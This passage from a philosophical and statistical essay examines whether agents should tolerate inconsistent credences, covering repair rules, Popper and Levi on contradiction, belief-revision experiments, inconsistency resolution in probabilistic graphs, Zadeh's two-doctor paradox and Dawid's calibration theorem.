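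Konek leaves open why the two measures should be similar. The measure for decisions depends on which choices a person is likely to face, which varies by situation, and it is hard to see why the measure for accuracy would vary with it. The proposal explains what it means for credences to guide action well better than betting losses do. But its claim that a single repair improves both accuracy and decisions assumes that the two measures are similar, and nobody has yet defended that assumption.

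Konek quotes Staffel as writing that her theory evaluates credences and can't by itself determine how particular people should change theirs. She doesn't claim that people should always move to the nearest consistent credences, so Joshua's case, in which the nearest repair led to a worse decision, is a weaker objection to her theory.

### Reasoning and learning while a conflict lasts

An agent that hasn't repaired a conflict still has to form new credences. Suppose the agent with credences of 0.2 in E and 0.7 in not-E also has a credence of 0.1 in F, which can't be true together with E, and now needs a credence in "E or F". Adding its credences in E and F gives 0.3. If it instead calculates E's probability from its credence in not-E, E gets 0.3 and the total is 0.4. Any credence from 0.3 to 0.4 keeps the guaranteed loss at ten cents, while a credence of 0.5 would double it.

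De Bona and Staffel explain Staffel's result that an agent can always fill a gap in this way without becoming more inconsistent. This gives inconsistent agents a rule for judging inferences. It also keeps the conflict over E from affecting the agent's credence in an unrelated claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that when two inconsistent agents learn new evidence, luck alone can make the less inconsistent agent the more inconsistent one. He proposes that if both update properly on the same evidence, the agent who started out less inconsistent should not end up more inconsistent.

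In his counterexample, two people have opinions about a coin whose chance of landing tails, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1. Each person's opinion is a curve over the possible values of θ, and a consistent curve has an area of 1 beneath it. After one toss, each person multiplies the curve by the probability of the result, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads.

| | A's curve | A's area | B's curve | B's area |
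|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1/(1 − θ) | Infinite | 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | π |
| After tails | θ/(1 − θ) | Infinite | √(θ/(1 − θ)) | π/2 |
| After heads | 1 | 1 | √((1 − θ)/θ) | π/2 |

A starts out infinitely far from consistency and B only finitely far. If the coin lands tails, B remains closer to consistency. If it lands heads, A becomes perfectly consistent and B doesn't, although neither has changed how it reasons. These cases matter in practice because B's curve is Jeffreys' prior, a standard starting point in Bayesian statistics.

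The weak point is that the update omits a step. A Bayesian would normally finish by dividing the curve by its area, so that the new area is 1. Without this step, even a consistent person who starts with a flat curve of height 1 ends up with an area of 1/2 after a single toss. Babic concedes that omitting the step would cause trouble for ordinary consistency too, but he replies that defenders of full consistency can restore it, whereas restoring it would erase the differences that De Bona and Staffel want to compare. With the step included, B becomes consistent after either result, and A only after heads. He concludes that what matters is the yes-or-no question of whether the area is finite, so that the agent can rescale the curve.

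Babic's target is the argument from accuracy, and he finds the one from betting losses compelling. De Bona and Staffel build their own updating rule on betting losses. They start with two people, Jane and Clara, who have the same credences:

- 0.4 that A and B are both true
- 0.4 that B is true and A is false
- 0.9 in B
- 0.1 in not-B

The first two imply 0.8 for B, so the credences are inconsistent and lead to a guaranteed loss of ten cents. Both women expect to find out whether B is true. If it is, Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 in A, and Clara a credence of 0.3.

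The usual rule is to divide 0.4 by 0.9, which gives about 0.44 for both A and not-A, and these add up to only 0.89. De Bona and Staffel's rule, tolerant conditionalization, requires that the plan add nothing to the loss a bookmaker can guarantee. The nearest consistent credences keep B at 0.9 and split the missing 0.1 between the first two, so any plan that gives A a credence from 4/9 to 5/9 passes. Jane's plan passes, but Clara's fails because it raises her guaranteed loss from ten cents to 23.

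Agents who carry out such a plan are consistent about the claims it covers, so Babic's reversal can't happen among them. He could answer that this proves his point, because the update has again erased the differences. But degrees of inconsistency still distinguish the plans in the example. Clara would also be consistent after learning B, and only the increase in her guaranteed loss shows that her plan fits her present credences worse than Jane's does. The rule helps Babic's A less, because no consistent curve is a finite distance from A's infinite curve.

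### When an agent doesn't know which source is wrong

De Bona and Staffel intend their rule for agents with "no insight into the origin of their incoherence". Such agents should change their credences conservatively. An agent that discovers the source of the error should correct the error, even if this breaks the rule.

Many agents are somewhere in between. Suppose the agent's two credences come from two sources, one of which gives the exact chance of E. That chance is 0.2 if the first source is right, and 0.3 if the second is right to give not-E 0.7. If the agent thinks the sources equally likely to be right, its best credence in E is the average, 0.25, which is also the nearest repair. If it is 90 per cent sure of the first source, its best credence is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21. Moving to 0.21 in E and 0.79 in not-E would worsen its score from 1.13 to 1.25 if E is true, but the expected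 score is 0.332, slightly better than the 0.335 for the nearest repair. Even modest evidence about the sources can therefore justify giving up the nearest repair's guarantee of improved accuracy.

If the agent has no such evidence, it can repair its credences or investigate further. The table gives its expected Brier scores when it considers the two sources equally likely to be right. It also gives the expected scores of another agent, which has credence 0.2 in both E and not-E and for which the chance of E is either 0.2 or 0.8.

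| | Credences 0.2 and 0.7 | Credences 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.380 | 0.680 |
| Nearest consistent credences | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| After learning which source is right | 0.370 | 0.320 |

In each column, finding out which source is right improves the expected score further, by the same amount as the repair did. The squared distance from consistency therefore also measures how much the agent can expect to gain by investigating, at least when one of two equally credible sources is exactly right. This gain is 0.18 for the second agent but only 0.005 for the first, which may be too little to justify investigating. An agent that moves to the nearest consistent credences without recording the distance gets the improvement from the repair, but can no longer tell how much it would gain by investigating.

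## The charge that tolerated conflicts stay unresolved

An agent that records how far its credences are from consistency can estimate how much it would gain by investigating, but it can also ignore this record. Critics of tolerance expect that it usually will, because an agent that has learned to tolerate a conflict has less reason to investigate it.

### Contradictions as problems

The philosopher Karl Popper made this charge against the followers of Hegel. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) describes science as trial and error. Scientists propose a theory, look for its weak points, test those as severely as they can, and discard the theory if it fails. Hegel's followers instead held that a thesis provokes an antithesis, and a synthesis then preserves the best of both. Popper grants that this sometimes happens. For example, the particle theory of light gave way to the wave theory,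 and part of the particle theory survives in the theory that replaced both.

The Hegelians concluded that contradictions are fruitful and that logic should allow them. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper replied that contradictions help knowledge grow only while people treat them as problems to be solved. If scientists tolerated a contradiction, they would have no incentive to change the theory that contains it.

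The collector with two jade dealers illustrates the charge. Credences of 0.95 and 0.05 can lead the collector to discover that jade is two minerals, but only if the collector finds the conflict between them intolerable. A collector who merely notes that the dealers disagree learns nothing about jade.

This is a strong argument against accepting a conflict, but a weaker one against delaying its repair. Popper himself defends, in a footnote, holding on to a theory for as long as possible, because people who gave up theories at the first difficulty would never find out how strong they were. Richardson calls inconsistency bad and does not welcome contradictions as the Hegelians did. He and Popper could agree about what an agent should do with a recorded conflict and still disagree about what it is likely to do.

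### Getting out of epistemic hell

Isaac Levi, a philosopher in the pragmatist tradition, thought that inconsistency is sometimes unavoidable but that an agent has to retreat from it. Suppose a woman believes that a restaurant closes on Mondays, then walks past it on a Monday and sees people eating inside. Looking through windows is a reliable way to form beliefs, so she comes to believe that the restaurant is open. Her beliefs are now inconsistent, though she did nothing wrong. Levi described such cases as the result of "deploying a reliable program for routine expansion", where expansion means adding a belief.

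Philosophers who study belief change call the state of holding contradictory beliefs "epistemic hell", because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Erik Olsson objected to Levi that a person who accepts both what she saw and an earlier belief that contradicts it seems to have no basis for choosing which to drop, since her beliefs equally support dropping either one or neither. Levi (2003), in *Contracting from epistemic hell is routine*, conceded that she can't resolve the contradiction by deliberating, but argued that she can follow a routine she designed while her beliefs were consistent. For example, she might have decided in advance to stop trusting a guidebook if it contradicted what she saw.

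Levi's hell is so bad partly because he equated belief with absolute certainty, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge and Inquiry*, a review of a book of essays on his philosophy, explains. A PDG likewise offers no guidance when its sources give the same claim probabilities of 1 and 0. Sources at 0.999 and 0.001 have a large inconsistency, about 5.5 nats, but they still have a best fit of 0.5, and an agent can still reason about which of them to distrust. So an agent with credences short of certainty can resolve the conflict by deliberating, which Levi's agent can't do. Levi's advice to settle on a routine beforehand may still be useful to such an agent.

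Otávio Bueno denies that the retreat is always necessary. In *Why Inconsistency Is Not Hell* (2010), he sets out to make room for inconsistency in science. According to a summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that a paraconsistent logic can keep a contradiction from spreading, and that a theory can be useful without being true. If scientists don't claim that a theory is true, a contradiction in it may do no damage.

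Bueno and Vickers, in *Is Science Inconsistent?*, list several theories that people have accused of inconsistency, among them Bohr's model of the atom and the early calculus. The calculus is the easiest to check. To find the slope of the curve y = x², its inventors increased x by a tiny amount h and divided the change in y by h:

((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h.

They then dropped the h and gave the slope as 2x. Dividing by h requires that h is not zero, but dropping it requires that h is zero. The philosopher George Berkeley complained about this in the 1730s, and mathematicians kept getting correct slopes for most of a century before they had definitions that removed the contradiction.

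It would have been a serious mistake to stop using the calculus until someone repaired it. But its users didn't reason freely from "h is zero and h is not zero". They followed rules for when to treat h as zero and when to treat it as nonzero, and critics kept objecting until mathematicians found a replacement. This fits Popper's account about as well as Bueno's. Davey (2014) argues more generally, in *Can good science be logically inconsistent?*, that nobody has yet stated an interesting view about inconsistent theories that departs from tradition, is plausibly true, and is supported by the usual case studies. At most, the calculus shows that people can act safely while a contradiction lasts if they have firm rules about what to infer from the contradiction.

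### Using a PDG too early

Richardson and Halpern describe a hopeful future for their probabilistic dependency graphs (PDGs), in which researchers pool their statistical models in a worldwide database. If two researchers' models, trained on data with different racial makeups, disagree, the database flags the conflict for review, and people resolve it through existing institutions. But they also concede in their ethics statement that people may rely on a PDG before it is consistent.

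Suppose one of the two models gives patients with a certain symptom a 0.9 probability of having a disease, the other gives them 0.3, and each is right about the population it came from. With equal weights, the best-fit probability is 0.66. A doctor who uses that figure will underestimate the risk for one group and overestimate it for the other. The graph's inconsistency of 0.49 nats is a warning, but only to a doctor who looks at it and has the time and authority to act on it. If the database returns only best-fit probabilities, most of its users will never see the warning.

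Tolerated conflicts get resolved only if someone reviews them, and the mathematics doesn't ensure that anyone will. This practical version of Popper's charge is harder to rebut than the philosophical one, because the person who benefits from a quick answer is often not the person who would have to resolve the conflict.

### What people do with conflicting beliefs

Whether people leave their conflicts unresolved is something psychologists can test. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, asked people groups of three related questions. In one group, the questions were whether whales have hair, whether they are mammals and whether every mammal has hair. Someone who answers "no", "yes" and "yes" has contradicted themselves. (The same goes for credences. Anyone who is 95 per cent sure of a "yes" to each of the last two questions must be at least 90 per cent sure that whales have hair.)

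In the first experiment, 500 American adults each answered one of four such groups of questions. About half saw the questions in the order above, which gives no hint that mammals matter until after the question about hair. The others saw them in reverse, so they had just thought about mammals when they came to whales. In the first order, 20.5 per cent gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 per cent in the reverse order. The real rate may be higher, because the researchers counted anyone who answered "I don't know" to any question as consistent.

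The participants then saw all three questions together with their own answers, and could choose which to change. People with inconsistent answers were much more likely to want to change something. Of the 83 people who wanted to change an answer, 70 per cent picked one that was responsible for an inconsistency. The percentages imply that about 70 people had given inconsistent answers, and at most 58 of them picked an answer responsible for the conflict. So at least a dozen left a contradiction in place after seeing their answers together.

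Some of them may have had a good reason. A person can say that all ducks lay eggs and then that male ducks don't, because "all ducks" first suggested every species and only later every individual. In a second experiment, with 274 people, Sommer and Lombrozo compared questions like this with questions like the one about whales. All participants saw the less helpful order. On the whale-type questions, 21.9 per cent were inconsistent. Of those, 42 per cent blamed their own answers and 56 per cent said they had interpreted the question differently. On the duck-type questions, 37.7 per cent were inconsistent, but only 8 per cent of those blamed their answers. For a deliberately cautious estimate, the researchers count only people who contradicted themselves on a whale-type question, chose to revise, and blamed their own answer. These people made up 8 per cent of the sample.

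The participants had no reason to want whales to be hairless. Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that inconsistent beliefs need no special explanation, such as a wish to protect a cherished opinion. People cannot check every belief against every other, so they correct conflicts mostly among beliefs they have in mind at the same time.

These results count both for and against tolerance. Nobody had recorded the conflicts, and people became more eager to revise their answers once they saw them side by side. A PDG is supposed to give an agent that view of its beliefs. But every participant already had all three beliefs in memory, and that alone didn't bring the conflict to anyone's attention. A PDG with thousands of arrows that nobody examines together would be no better. The experiments took only three or four minutes, so they can't show whether people who live with a known conflict for years stop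 caring about it, as Popper's argument predicts.

### Explaining a conflict away

When people do confront a contradiction, they don't usually look for the smallest repair. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave participants everyday statements followed by a fact that didn't fit. For example, participants read that worried people find it difficult to concentrate and that a certain person was worried, then learned that this person had no difficulty concentrating. The researchers intended participants to accept the new fact and restore consistency either by giving up the rule about worried people or by denying that this person was worried.

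| Experiment | People | Task | "Non-minimal" revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | Explain the conflict in their own words | 416 of 499 (83%) |
| 2 | 60 | Revise the statements after reading an explanation from a trustworthy source | 413 of 483 (86%) |
| 3 | 60 | The same, with several specific cases in place of each general rule | 317 of 472 (67%) |

The typical explanation was an exception to the rule, such as that people with good coping strategies can concentrate even when they are worried.

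"Non-minimal" means something different in the third experiment. In the first two, the researchers generally counted a revision as non-minimal if it changed a rule and minimal if it changed a fact, because a rule contains more information. But revising the rule about worried people takes only one change, and Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that classical belief revision theory considers changing the rule and changing the fact equally acceptable. The 83 and 86 per cent therefore show that people prefer to give up rules, not that they change more statements than they need to.

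The third experiment, in which the researchers counted changes, supports the stronger claim. In the two simpler kinds of problem, one change was enough, but participants averaged 2.14 and 2.87. In the most complex kind, two changes were enough, but they averaged 3.81. Once participants had accepted that coping strategies matter, they presumably also doubted what the statements said about other worried people.

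This is a sensible way to treat a conflict if the explanation is true. An exception for people with coping strategies adds a variable that the original rule lacked, just as the collector needs a variable for the type of mineral. The smallest repair, the basis of Thimm's measure, would not have added it. But all the participants in the first experiment easily found an explanation, and nobody checked whether any of the explanations was correct. If people can invent a plausible exception for any contradiction within a minute or two, they can also resolve a conflict too easily, without the investigation it deserved.

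### Repairing one part at a time

Defenders of tolerance can answer the charge by giving a procedure for resolving conflicts. Gabbay and Hunter argued earlier that an inconsistency is useful to people who know how to act on it. Samiei and colleagues give a general four-step method for PDGs, called local inconsistency resolution.

1. **Choose which beliefs to attend to.** Each arrow gets an attention weight, which plays the part of its confidence weight for the moment. An arrow with weight 0 is out of mind.
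2. **Choose which beliefs may change.** A belief under no control stays fixed, one under slight control can move a little, and one under full control can move all the way to the value that fits best.
3. **Reduce the conflict.** The program calculates the degree of inconsistency of the beliefs under attention and adjusts the changeable ones in whatever direction lowers it fastest.
4. **Choose again and repeat.**

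Control matters because agents rarely want to revise everything equally. A scientist, for example, would rather change a theory than an observation. The choice of which beliefs to control can also decide the outcome, as when Grok attends to all three of her beliefs but has full control over only one.

| The belief Grok may change | What the repair does | Inconsistency left (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Guns are illegal | Lowers it from 0.95 to 0.164 | 0 |
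| Floomps are illegal | Raises it from 0.1 to 1 | 0.004 |
| The link between the two | Raises the probability that guns are illegal if floomps are legal from 0.08 to at least 0.94 | 0 |

All three repairs remove or nearly remove the conflict, but they leave her with quite different opinions about the law. The middle one turns her weak belief that floomps are legal into certainty that they are illegal.

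Attention matters because a conflict may be noticeable only when the beliefs are considered together. Leaving out any one of Grok's three beliefs removes nearly all the conflict, so a program that compared them in pairs would detect almost none of it.

A repair can also move a conflict somewhere else. Suppose Grok believes with probability 0.05 that the local shops sell guns, and assumes that they do if and only if guns are legal. This fits her 0.95 perfectly. If she attends only to her three original beliefs and lowers the 0.95 to 0.164, she removes the conflict among them but creates another of the same size, about 1.02 nats, between her new opinion about guns and her opinion about the shops, which she isn't looking at.

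This can't happen if the program attends to everything and limits only what may change. It is then reducing the total itself, so a small enough step never increases it. The EM algorithm, a standard way to fit a statistical model when some data are missing, works this way by alternating between estimating what the missing data might be and adjusting the model to fit those estimates. Samiei and colleagues prove that EM is a special case of their method.

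Another special case is the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The two networks take turns, with different attention weights for each. A change that lowers the inconsistency under one network's weights raises it by the same amount under the other's. Repeated local repairs therefore don't reduce a shared total, and there is no general reason to expect them to converge. Samiei and colleagues leave open the question of when their method converges.

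### Small tests

Samiei and colleagues tried the method on four small PDGs, the smallest with four variables and three arrows and the largest with seven variables and six arrows. They filled in the probabilities at random and pointed several arrows at the same variables to create conflicts. The program could change every table, and it ran 20 rounds of repairs under each of three policies for directing attention.

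| Attention in each round | Inconsistency removed, on average | Distortion, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every arrow | 99.2% | 0.39 |
| A random half of the arrows | 72.2% | 0.26 |
| All arrows touching one random variable | 99.4% | 0.32 |

Distortion is the total variation distance between the best-fit distributions before and after the repairs. This distance equals the largest change in the probability of any event, so a distortion of 0.39 means that the best-fit probability of some event moved by 39 percentage points.

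Attending to one variable at a time worked as well as attending to everything, which is encouraging for agents that can't examine all their beliefs at once. Attending to a random half of the arrows worked less well, probably because it often separated conflicting beliefs. The results for distortion are less clear. The text accompanying the experiments says focusing on one variable distorted beliefs the most, especially in the larger graphs, but average distortion was highest when attending to everything.

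The graphs were tiny, and even the largest had fewer arrows than a serious agent would need for a single topic. A more basic limitation is that the probabilities were random, so there was no right answer to compare the results with. The tests show that the method can remove conflicts, but not that it makes an agent's beliefs more accurate. Critics of tolerance could fairly ask for evidence of improved accuracy.

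### Cheap repairs

Samiei and colleagues point out that an agent that only wants to lower its inconsistency could simply delete all its beliefs or make them all uniform. For example, if Grok gives probability 0.5 to guns being illegal, to floomps being illegal, and to the two having the same legal status, her beliefs are perfectly consistent even though she knows nothing about the law.

They introduced the measure of distortion to check for this kind of destruction, but it doesn't do so reliably. Setting all Grok's beliefs to 0.5, which represents complete ignorance, changes her best-fit distribution by only 0.25. Lowering just her belief about guns to 0.164 changes it by 0.49, even though her other two beliefs stay unchanged. The original best fit was already a compromise between conflicting numbers, with guns illegal at 0.66 and floomps illegal at 0.37, so complete ignorance is closer to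 it than a definite answer is. A low distortion therefore means only that the repair stayed close to the old compromise, and the agent may still have lost what it knew.

Another easy way to remove an inconsistency is to tamper with the evidence. Suppose somebody has labelled a photograph "cat", but an image classifier gives that label a probability of only 0.2. Engineers normally reduce the inconsistency by training the classifier. They could also change the label to match the classifier's prediction, or alter the photograph slightly until the classifier gives "cat" a high probability, which is how attackers make adversarial examples. Mathematically, all three resolve the same conflict, and whether the result is learning or deception depends only on whether the classifier, the label or the photograph is allowed to change.

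Wishful thinking is the same sort of repair. Samiei and colleagues show how to put an agent's preferences into a PDG by adding an optimistic belief that bad outcomes don't happen. The worse the outcome the agent expects, the more this belief conflicts with the rest. If Grok owns a gun and would hate to be arrested, she can reduce the conflict by leaving the gun at home, by no longer minding arrest, or by persuading herself that guns are legal. Minimizing inconsistency leads her to the choice with the highest expected utility, as ordinary decision theory recommends, if her beliefs about the world are fixed and only her action can change. If those beliefs can change too, she may instead persuade herself that guns are legal.

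That opinion would probably cause her more conflict later, for instance when a police officer stops her. But an agent that looks only at its present inconsistency can't take this into account. Grok also has a motive to lower her credence from 0.95 to 0.164, because she wants to keep her gun, and she could defend that repair on respectable grounds. Someone who saw only her final credences couldn't tell whether she had reasoned from her beliefs about floomps or from what she wanted.

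Local inconsistency resolution therefore needs a good policy for directing attention and control, and the method leaves that policy to whoever runs it. Levi's advice applies here, although he gave it for beliefs held with certainty. An agent can choose the policy before it knows which repair will be convenient. Grok might decide before she travels that her wishes may change what she does but never what she believes about the law, and that she will go to the library whenever a conflict exceeds half a nat. Such a rule would also partly answer Popper, because she would have to look into a conflict even after it had stopped bothering her.

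## Whether a consistent model loses sight of conflict

Grok can follow her rule about going to the library only if she can see when her beliefs conflict. Defenders of consistency reply that she doesn't need inconsistent credences for that. If a consistent model includes the reliability of her sources, a disagreement between them will lower her trust in them. In 1984, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published a puzzle about two doctors that is a good test of this reply.

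Two doctors each give a patient a 0.01 probability of having a brain tumour, but one gives meningitis 0.99 and the other gives concussion 0.99. When their opinions are combined, a standard rule for combining evidence assigns the tumour a probability of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

### Dempster's rule

The statistician Arthur Dempster devised the rule, and Glenn Shafer built a theory of evidence around it in the 1970s. In this theory, each source divides one unit of "mass" among sets of possibilities. A doctor who can exclude only concussion may put mass on "meningitis or tumour" without splitting it between the two. To combine two sources, the rule multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the possibilities that both sets contain.

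Zadeh's doctors put all their mass on single diseases, so there are only four products, which *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) works through.

| | Concussion (0.99) | Tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis (0.99) | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
| Tumour (0.01) | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, tumour |

Three of the products, which total 0.9999, are conflict because no single disease fits both opinions. Dempster's rule discards them and rescales the rest to add up to 1, so the tumour gets 0.0001/0.0001, which is 1.

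Discarding the conflict can be correct. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes one source that supports a claim and another that opposes it. Suppose the supporter has decisive evidence with probability 0.8, the opponent has it with probability 0.3, and a source without it knows nothing. They can't both have decisive evidence, so one can discard the 24 per cent of cases in which both would. The supporter alone has it in 56 per cent of the original cases, which is 74 per cent of those that remain. A simulation that redrew every contradictory case gave the same answer. But the same method discards 9,999 of every 10,000 cases in the example of Zadeh's doctors and relies entirely on the one left.

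*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) points out that Dempster's rule assumes neither doctor can be wrong. If so, even that answer is right. One doctor gives concussion no probability and the other gives meningitis none, so a tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible. Multiplying the probabilities in the ordinary way leads to the same conclusion, as does a PDG with equal weights. However, the PDG's degree of inconsistency is 9.2 nats, nearly twenty times that of two sources that give the same event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3.

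The tumour gets a probability of 1 mainly because each doctor gives zero probability to the other's favoured diagnosis. If each doctor moved just 0.001 from their own favoured diagnosis to the other's, the tumour's probability would fall from 1 to about 0.05.

Rescaling can also hide a conflict without producing an absurd result. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) discusses a case in which the second doctor's opinion has no effect, however strongly the doctors disagree. For example, suppose the first doctor puts 0.7 on meningitis and 0.3 on "meningitis or tumour". The second puts 0.8 on concussion, 0.1 on "meningitis or tumour" and 0.1 on "any of the three". Dempster's rule discards the 0.8 and returns exactly the first doctor's numbers. It would return the same numbers if the second doctor had put only 0.1 on concussion and divided the rest between the other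 two sets, so the result alone doesn't show how strongly the doctors disagreed.

### Keeping the conflict as an alarm

The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets preferred to keep the conflict, so his version of the theory leaves the 0.9999 on the empty set, which contains no diseases. Smets (1992), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, traces the decision to a discussion with Zadeh and Ronald Yager in Acapulco in 1980.

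A large mass on the empty set may mean that the patient has a disease missing from the list. It may also mean that some of the evidence is bad, in which case Smets would look for the least reliable piece and discount or drop it. He gives no threshold for how much conflict is acceptable, and says that reducing it requires information from outside the model.

A source that disagrees with the others may still be reliable. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* (Lefèvre and Elouedi, 2013) gives the example of several sensors looking for a target. The sensor that disagrees may be broken, or it may be the only one with a clear view past an obstacle.

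Lefèvre and Elouedi also point out that the conflict mass, which Smets uses as a warning, grows as sources accumulate, even when they agree. If ten doctors all give meningitis 0.9 and concussion 0.1, the conflict mass after combining their opinions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 0.1¹⁰, or about 0.65. Lefèvre and Elouedi's remedy keeps conflict mass only to the extent that the opinions differ, and removes the rest by rescaling, as Dempster did. A PDG doesn't have this problem, since identical sources always have an inconsistency of zero.

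Even a reliable warning of conflict may not change the decision. To get probabilities to act on, Smets divides by the mass that isn't in conflict, which brings the probability of a tumour back to 1. A hospital that automated this step would treat the patient for a tumour, just as it would under Dempster's rule.

Zadeh suggested refusing to combine such sources. Zadeh and Ralescu (1986), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, imagine a table of individuals in which each source has filled in one column. The sources are combinable only if such a table can exist without the two columns contradicting each other. This test excludes the two doctors, but also two sources that assign probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 to the same claim. Ordinary probability distributions pass only if they are identical, so a hospital that followed the test could never combine two different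 estimates of the same risk.

### Modelling the doctors

A less drastic response is to allow that a doctor may be wrong. Rolf Haenni made this reply in 2005, according to the R Project's *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for a statistical package. He blamed Zadeh's result on how Zadeh had modelled the situation, not on Dempster's rule. If one assumes only that at least one doctor is right, the tumour gets about 0.01 and each of the other diagnoses about 0.495.

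Another method is to discount each opinion by the doctor's reliability. If each doctor is 90 per cent reliable, this means multiplying their masses by 0.9 and putting the remaining 0.1 on "any of the three". Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01, and leaves 0.05 on "any of the three". The result is now sensible, although the conflict mass before rescaling is still 0.81.

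A fully Bayesian model can do the same and also estimate how reliable the doctors are. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) describes a model with a hidden variable for each source's reliability. Reliable sources report the truth, and unreliable ones report at random. Hartmann and the philosopher Luc Bovens had developed this approach in their work on testimony.

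The model needs a small change to fit Zadeh's doctors, because they give probabilities instead of a plain answer. Suppose the three diseases are equally likely at first, and that an unreliable doctor gives opinions like these as often as a reliable one does, but regardless of the patient's disease. Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities as follows.

| Who is reliable | Before the opinions | After |
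|---|---|---|
| Both doctors | 0.81 | 0.001 |
| Only the first | 0.09 | 0.473 |
| Only the second | 0.09 | 0.473 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.053 |

Meningitis and concussion each get a probability of 0.49, and the tumour gets 0.03. The hospital's trust in each doctor has fallen from 0.9 to 0.47, so the conflict is visible in a consistent set of credences.

The model can also show which doctor is probably wrong, which dividing a PDG's inconsistency among its arrows can't do. If a third doctor, as reliable as the others, agrees with the first, the probability of meningitis rises to 0.96. Trust in the first doctor recovers to 0.93, and trust in the second drops to 0.03.

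E. T. Jaynes showed that conflict can also revive explanations that an agent had all but dismissed. In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, he considers a telepathy experiment in which a Mrs Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. Luck would have given her about 7,420, and the difference is too large to be chance. Jaynes still didn't believe in telepathy, because the result also supported hypotheses such as error or deception by the experimenters, which he had thought more likely than telepathy from the start. A later investigator found that one of the experimenters, Samuel Soal, had manipulated data in another telepathy study.

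On this evidence, Richardson and Halpern's worry about forced consistency applies mainly to models that contain only facts about the world. A model that also contains the sources keeps the sign of conflict and uses it, as in the two-watches argument, where the traveller's beliefs stayed consistent throughout.

### An explanation the model leaves out

But suppose the patient had meningitis, became feverish, fell and hit their head. Both doctors are right about what they saw, but the model assumes that the patient has exactly one disease. Under that assumption, their disagreement means that at least one of them is unreliable or has been very unlucky. After the third opinion, the hospital has almost no trust left in the one doctor who noticed the concussion.

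If the hospital had given "both meningitis and concussion" an initial probability of just 0.01, the first two opinions would have raised it to 0.29. This assumes that a patient with both looks to each doctor like someone with only the disease that doctor named. The third opinion would have raised it to 0.45, and trust in the second doctor would also be 0.45 instead of 0.03.

So the model can revive a neglected hypothesis, but not one that was left out. As Haenni and Hartmann note, a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0 stays at 0 however many reports come in. The model then misses the explanation and, worse, responds to the conflict by assigning a high probability to a good source being unreliable, which might lead the hospital to ignore that source later.

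One could add a catch-all hypothesis, "something we haven't thought of". But Bayes' rule requires the probability of the doctors' opinions if that hypothesis were true, and nobody can calculate this for an explanation nobody has described. It would have to be guessed, and the guess would largely determine how much the catch-all's probability rises. Smets's empty set avoids the guess by recording only that the listed explanations fit badly, so the hospital can't use it to determine how likely a new explanation is.

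### Certain of being calibrated

Consistent forecasters have a related blind spot about their own calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days to which they give a 0.3 probability of rain, on 60 per cent of the days to which they give 0.6, and so on. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a consistent forecaster who sees each day's weather before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. They must also be certain of being calibrated on any endless series of days that they could pick using only what they knew beforehand, such as days that follow a storm.

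Each forecast is the forecaster's best expectation given everything they have seen. From the forecaster's point of view, the errors are therefore not biased in either direction and must average out to zero over many days.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that it rains with probability 0.3 each day, independently of every other day. Over the next ten years, it rains on 60 per cent of days. The forecaster still says 0.3 and is still certain that the long-run frequency will be 30 per cent. These credences satisfy every rule of probability, but they imply that so much rain in ten years was extremely improbable.

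Few real forecasters are so stubborn. A forecaster who began with an open mind about the daily chance of rain would be forecasting close to 0.6 within a few months. But this forecaster is just as certain of being calibrated, and can also be wrong about it. If wet and dry days alternate, they will settle on forecasts of about 0.5, even though it rains after every dry day. The statistician David Oakes proved in 1985 that for every prior, there is some pattern of outcomes for which its forecasts are miscalibrated.

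Dawid thought his theorem damaged the idea that consistency is all one can ask of a forecaster. The theorem leaves the arguments for consistency intact, since neither the Dutch book argument nor the accuracy argument implies that consistent forecasts will be calibrated. But it does undermine the hope that a consistent agent will discover from its own credences that its whole model is wrong. A forecaster with a poor record may suspect that their forecasts will go on being too low, but their own joint distribution rules this out.

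### Checks from outside

Statisticians get around this by checking the model against the data, a step that updating doesn't require. In 1980, George Box recommended asking how surprising the data are under the model's predictions from before it was updated.

Suppose a clerk expects a parcel to weigh 10 kilograms, with a standard deviation of 1, and a scale with the same standard deviation reads 16. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 13 with a standard deviation of 0.7. A clerk who expected 13 and read 13 would end up with the same credences, so the final estimate contains no sign of the conflict. Box's check compares the reading with the clerk's original prediction for it, which was 10 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Under that prediction, the chance of a reading at least this far off was about 1 in 45,000.

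A richer model could have revealed the problem without Box's check. If the clerk had allowed a 1 per cent chance that the scale was broken and would show any number from 0 to 100, the reading of 16 would have raised that chance to 74 per cent. The check is useful when the clerk hasn't thought to include a broken scale in the model.

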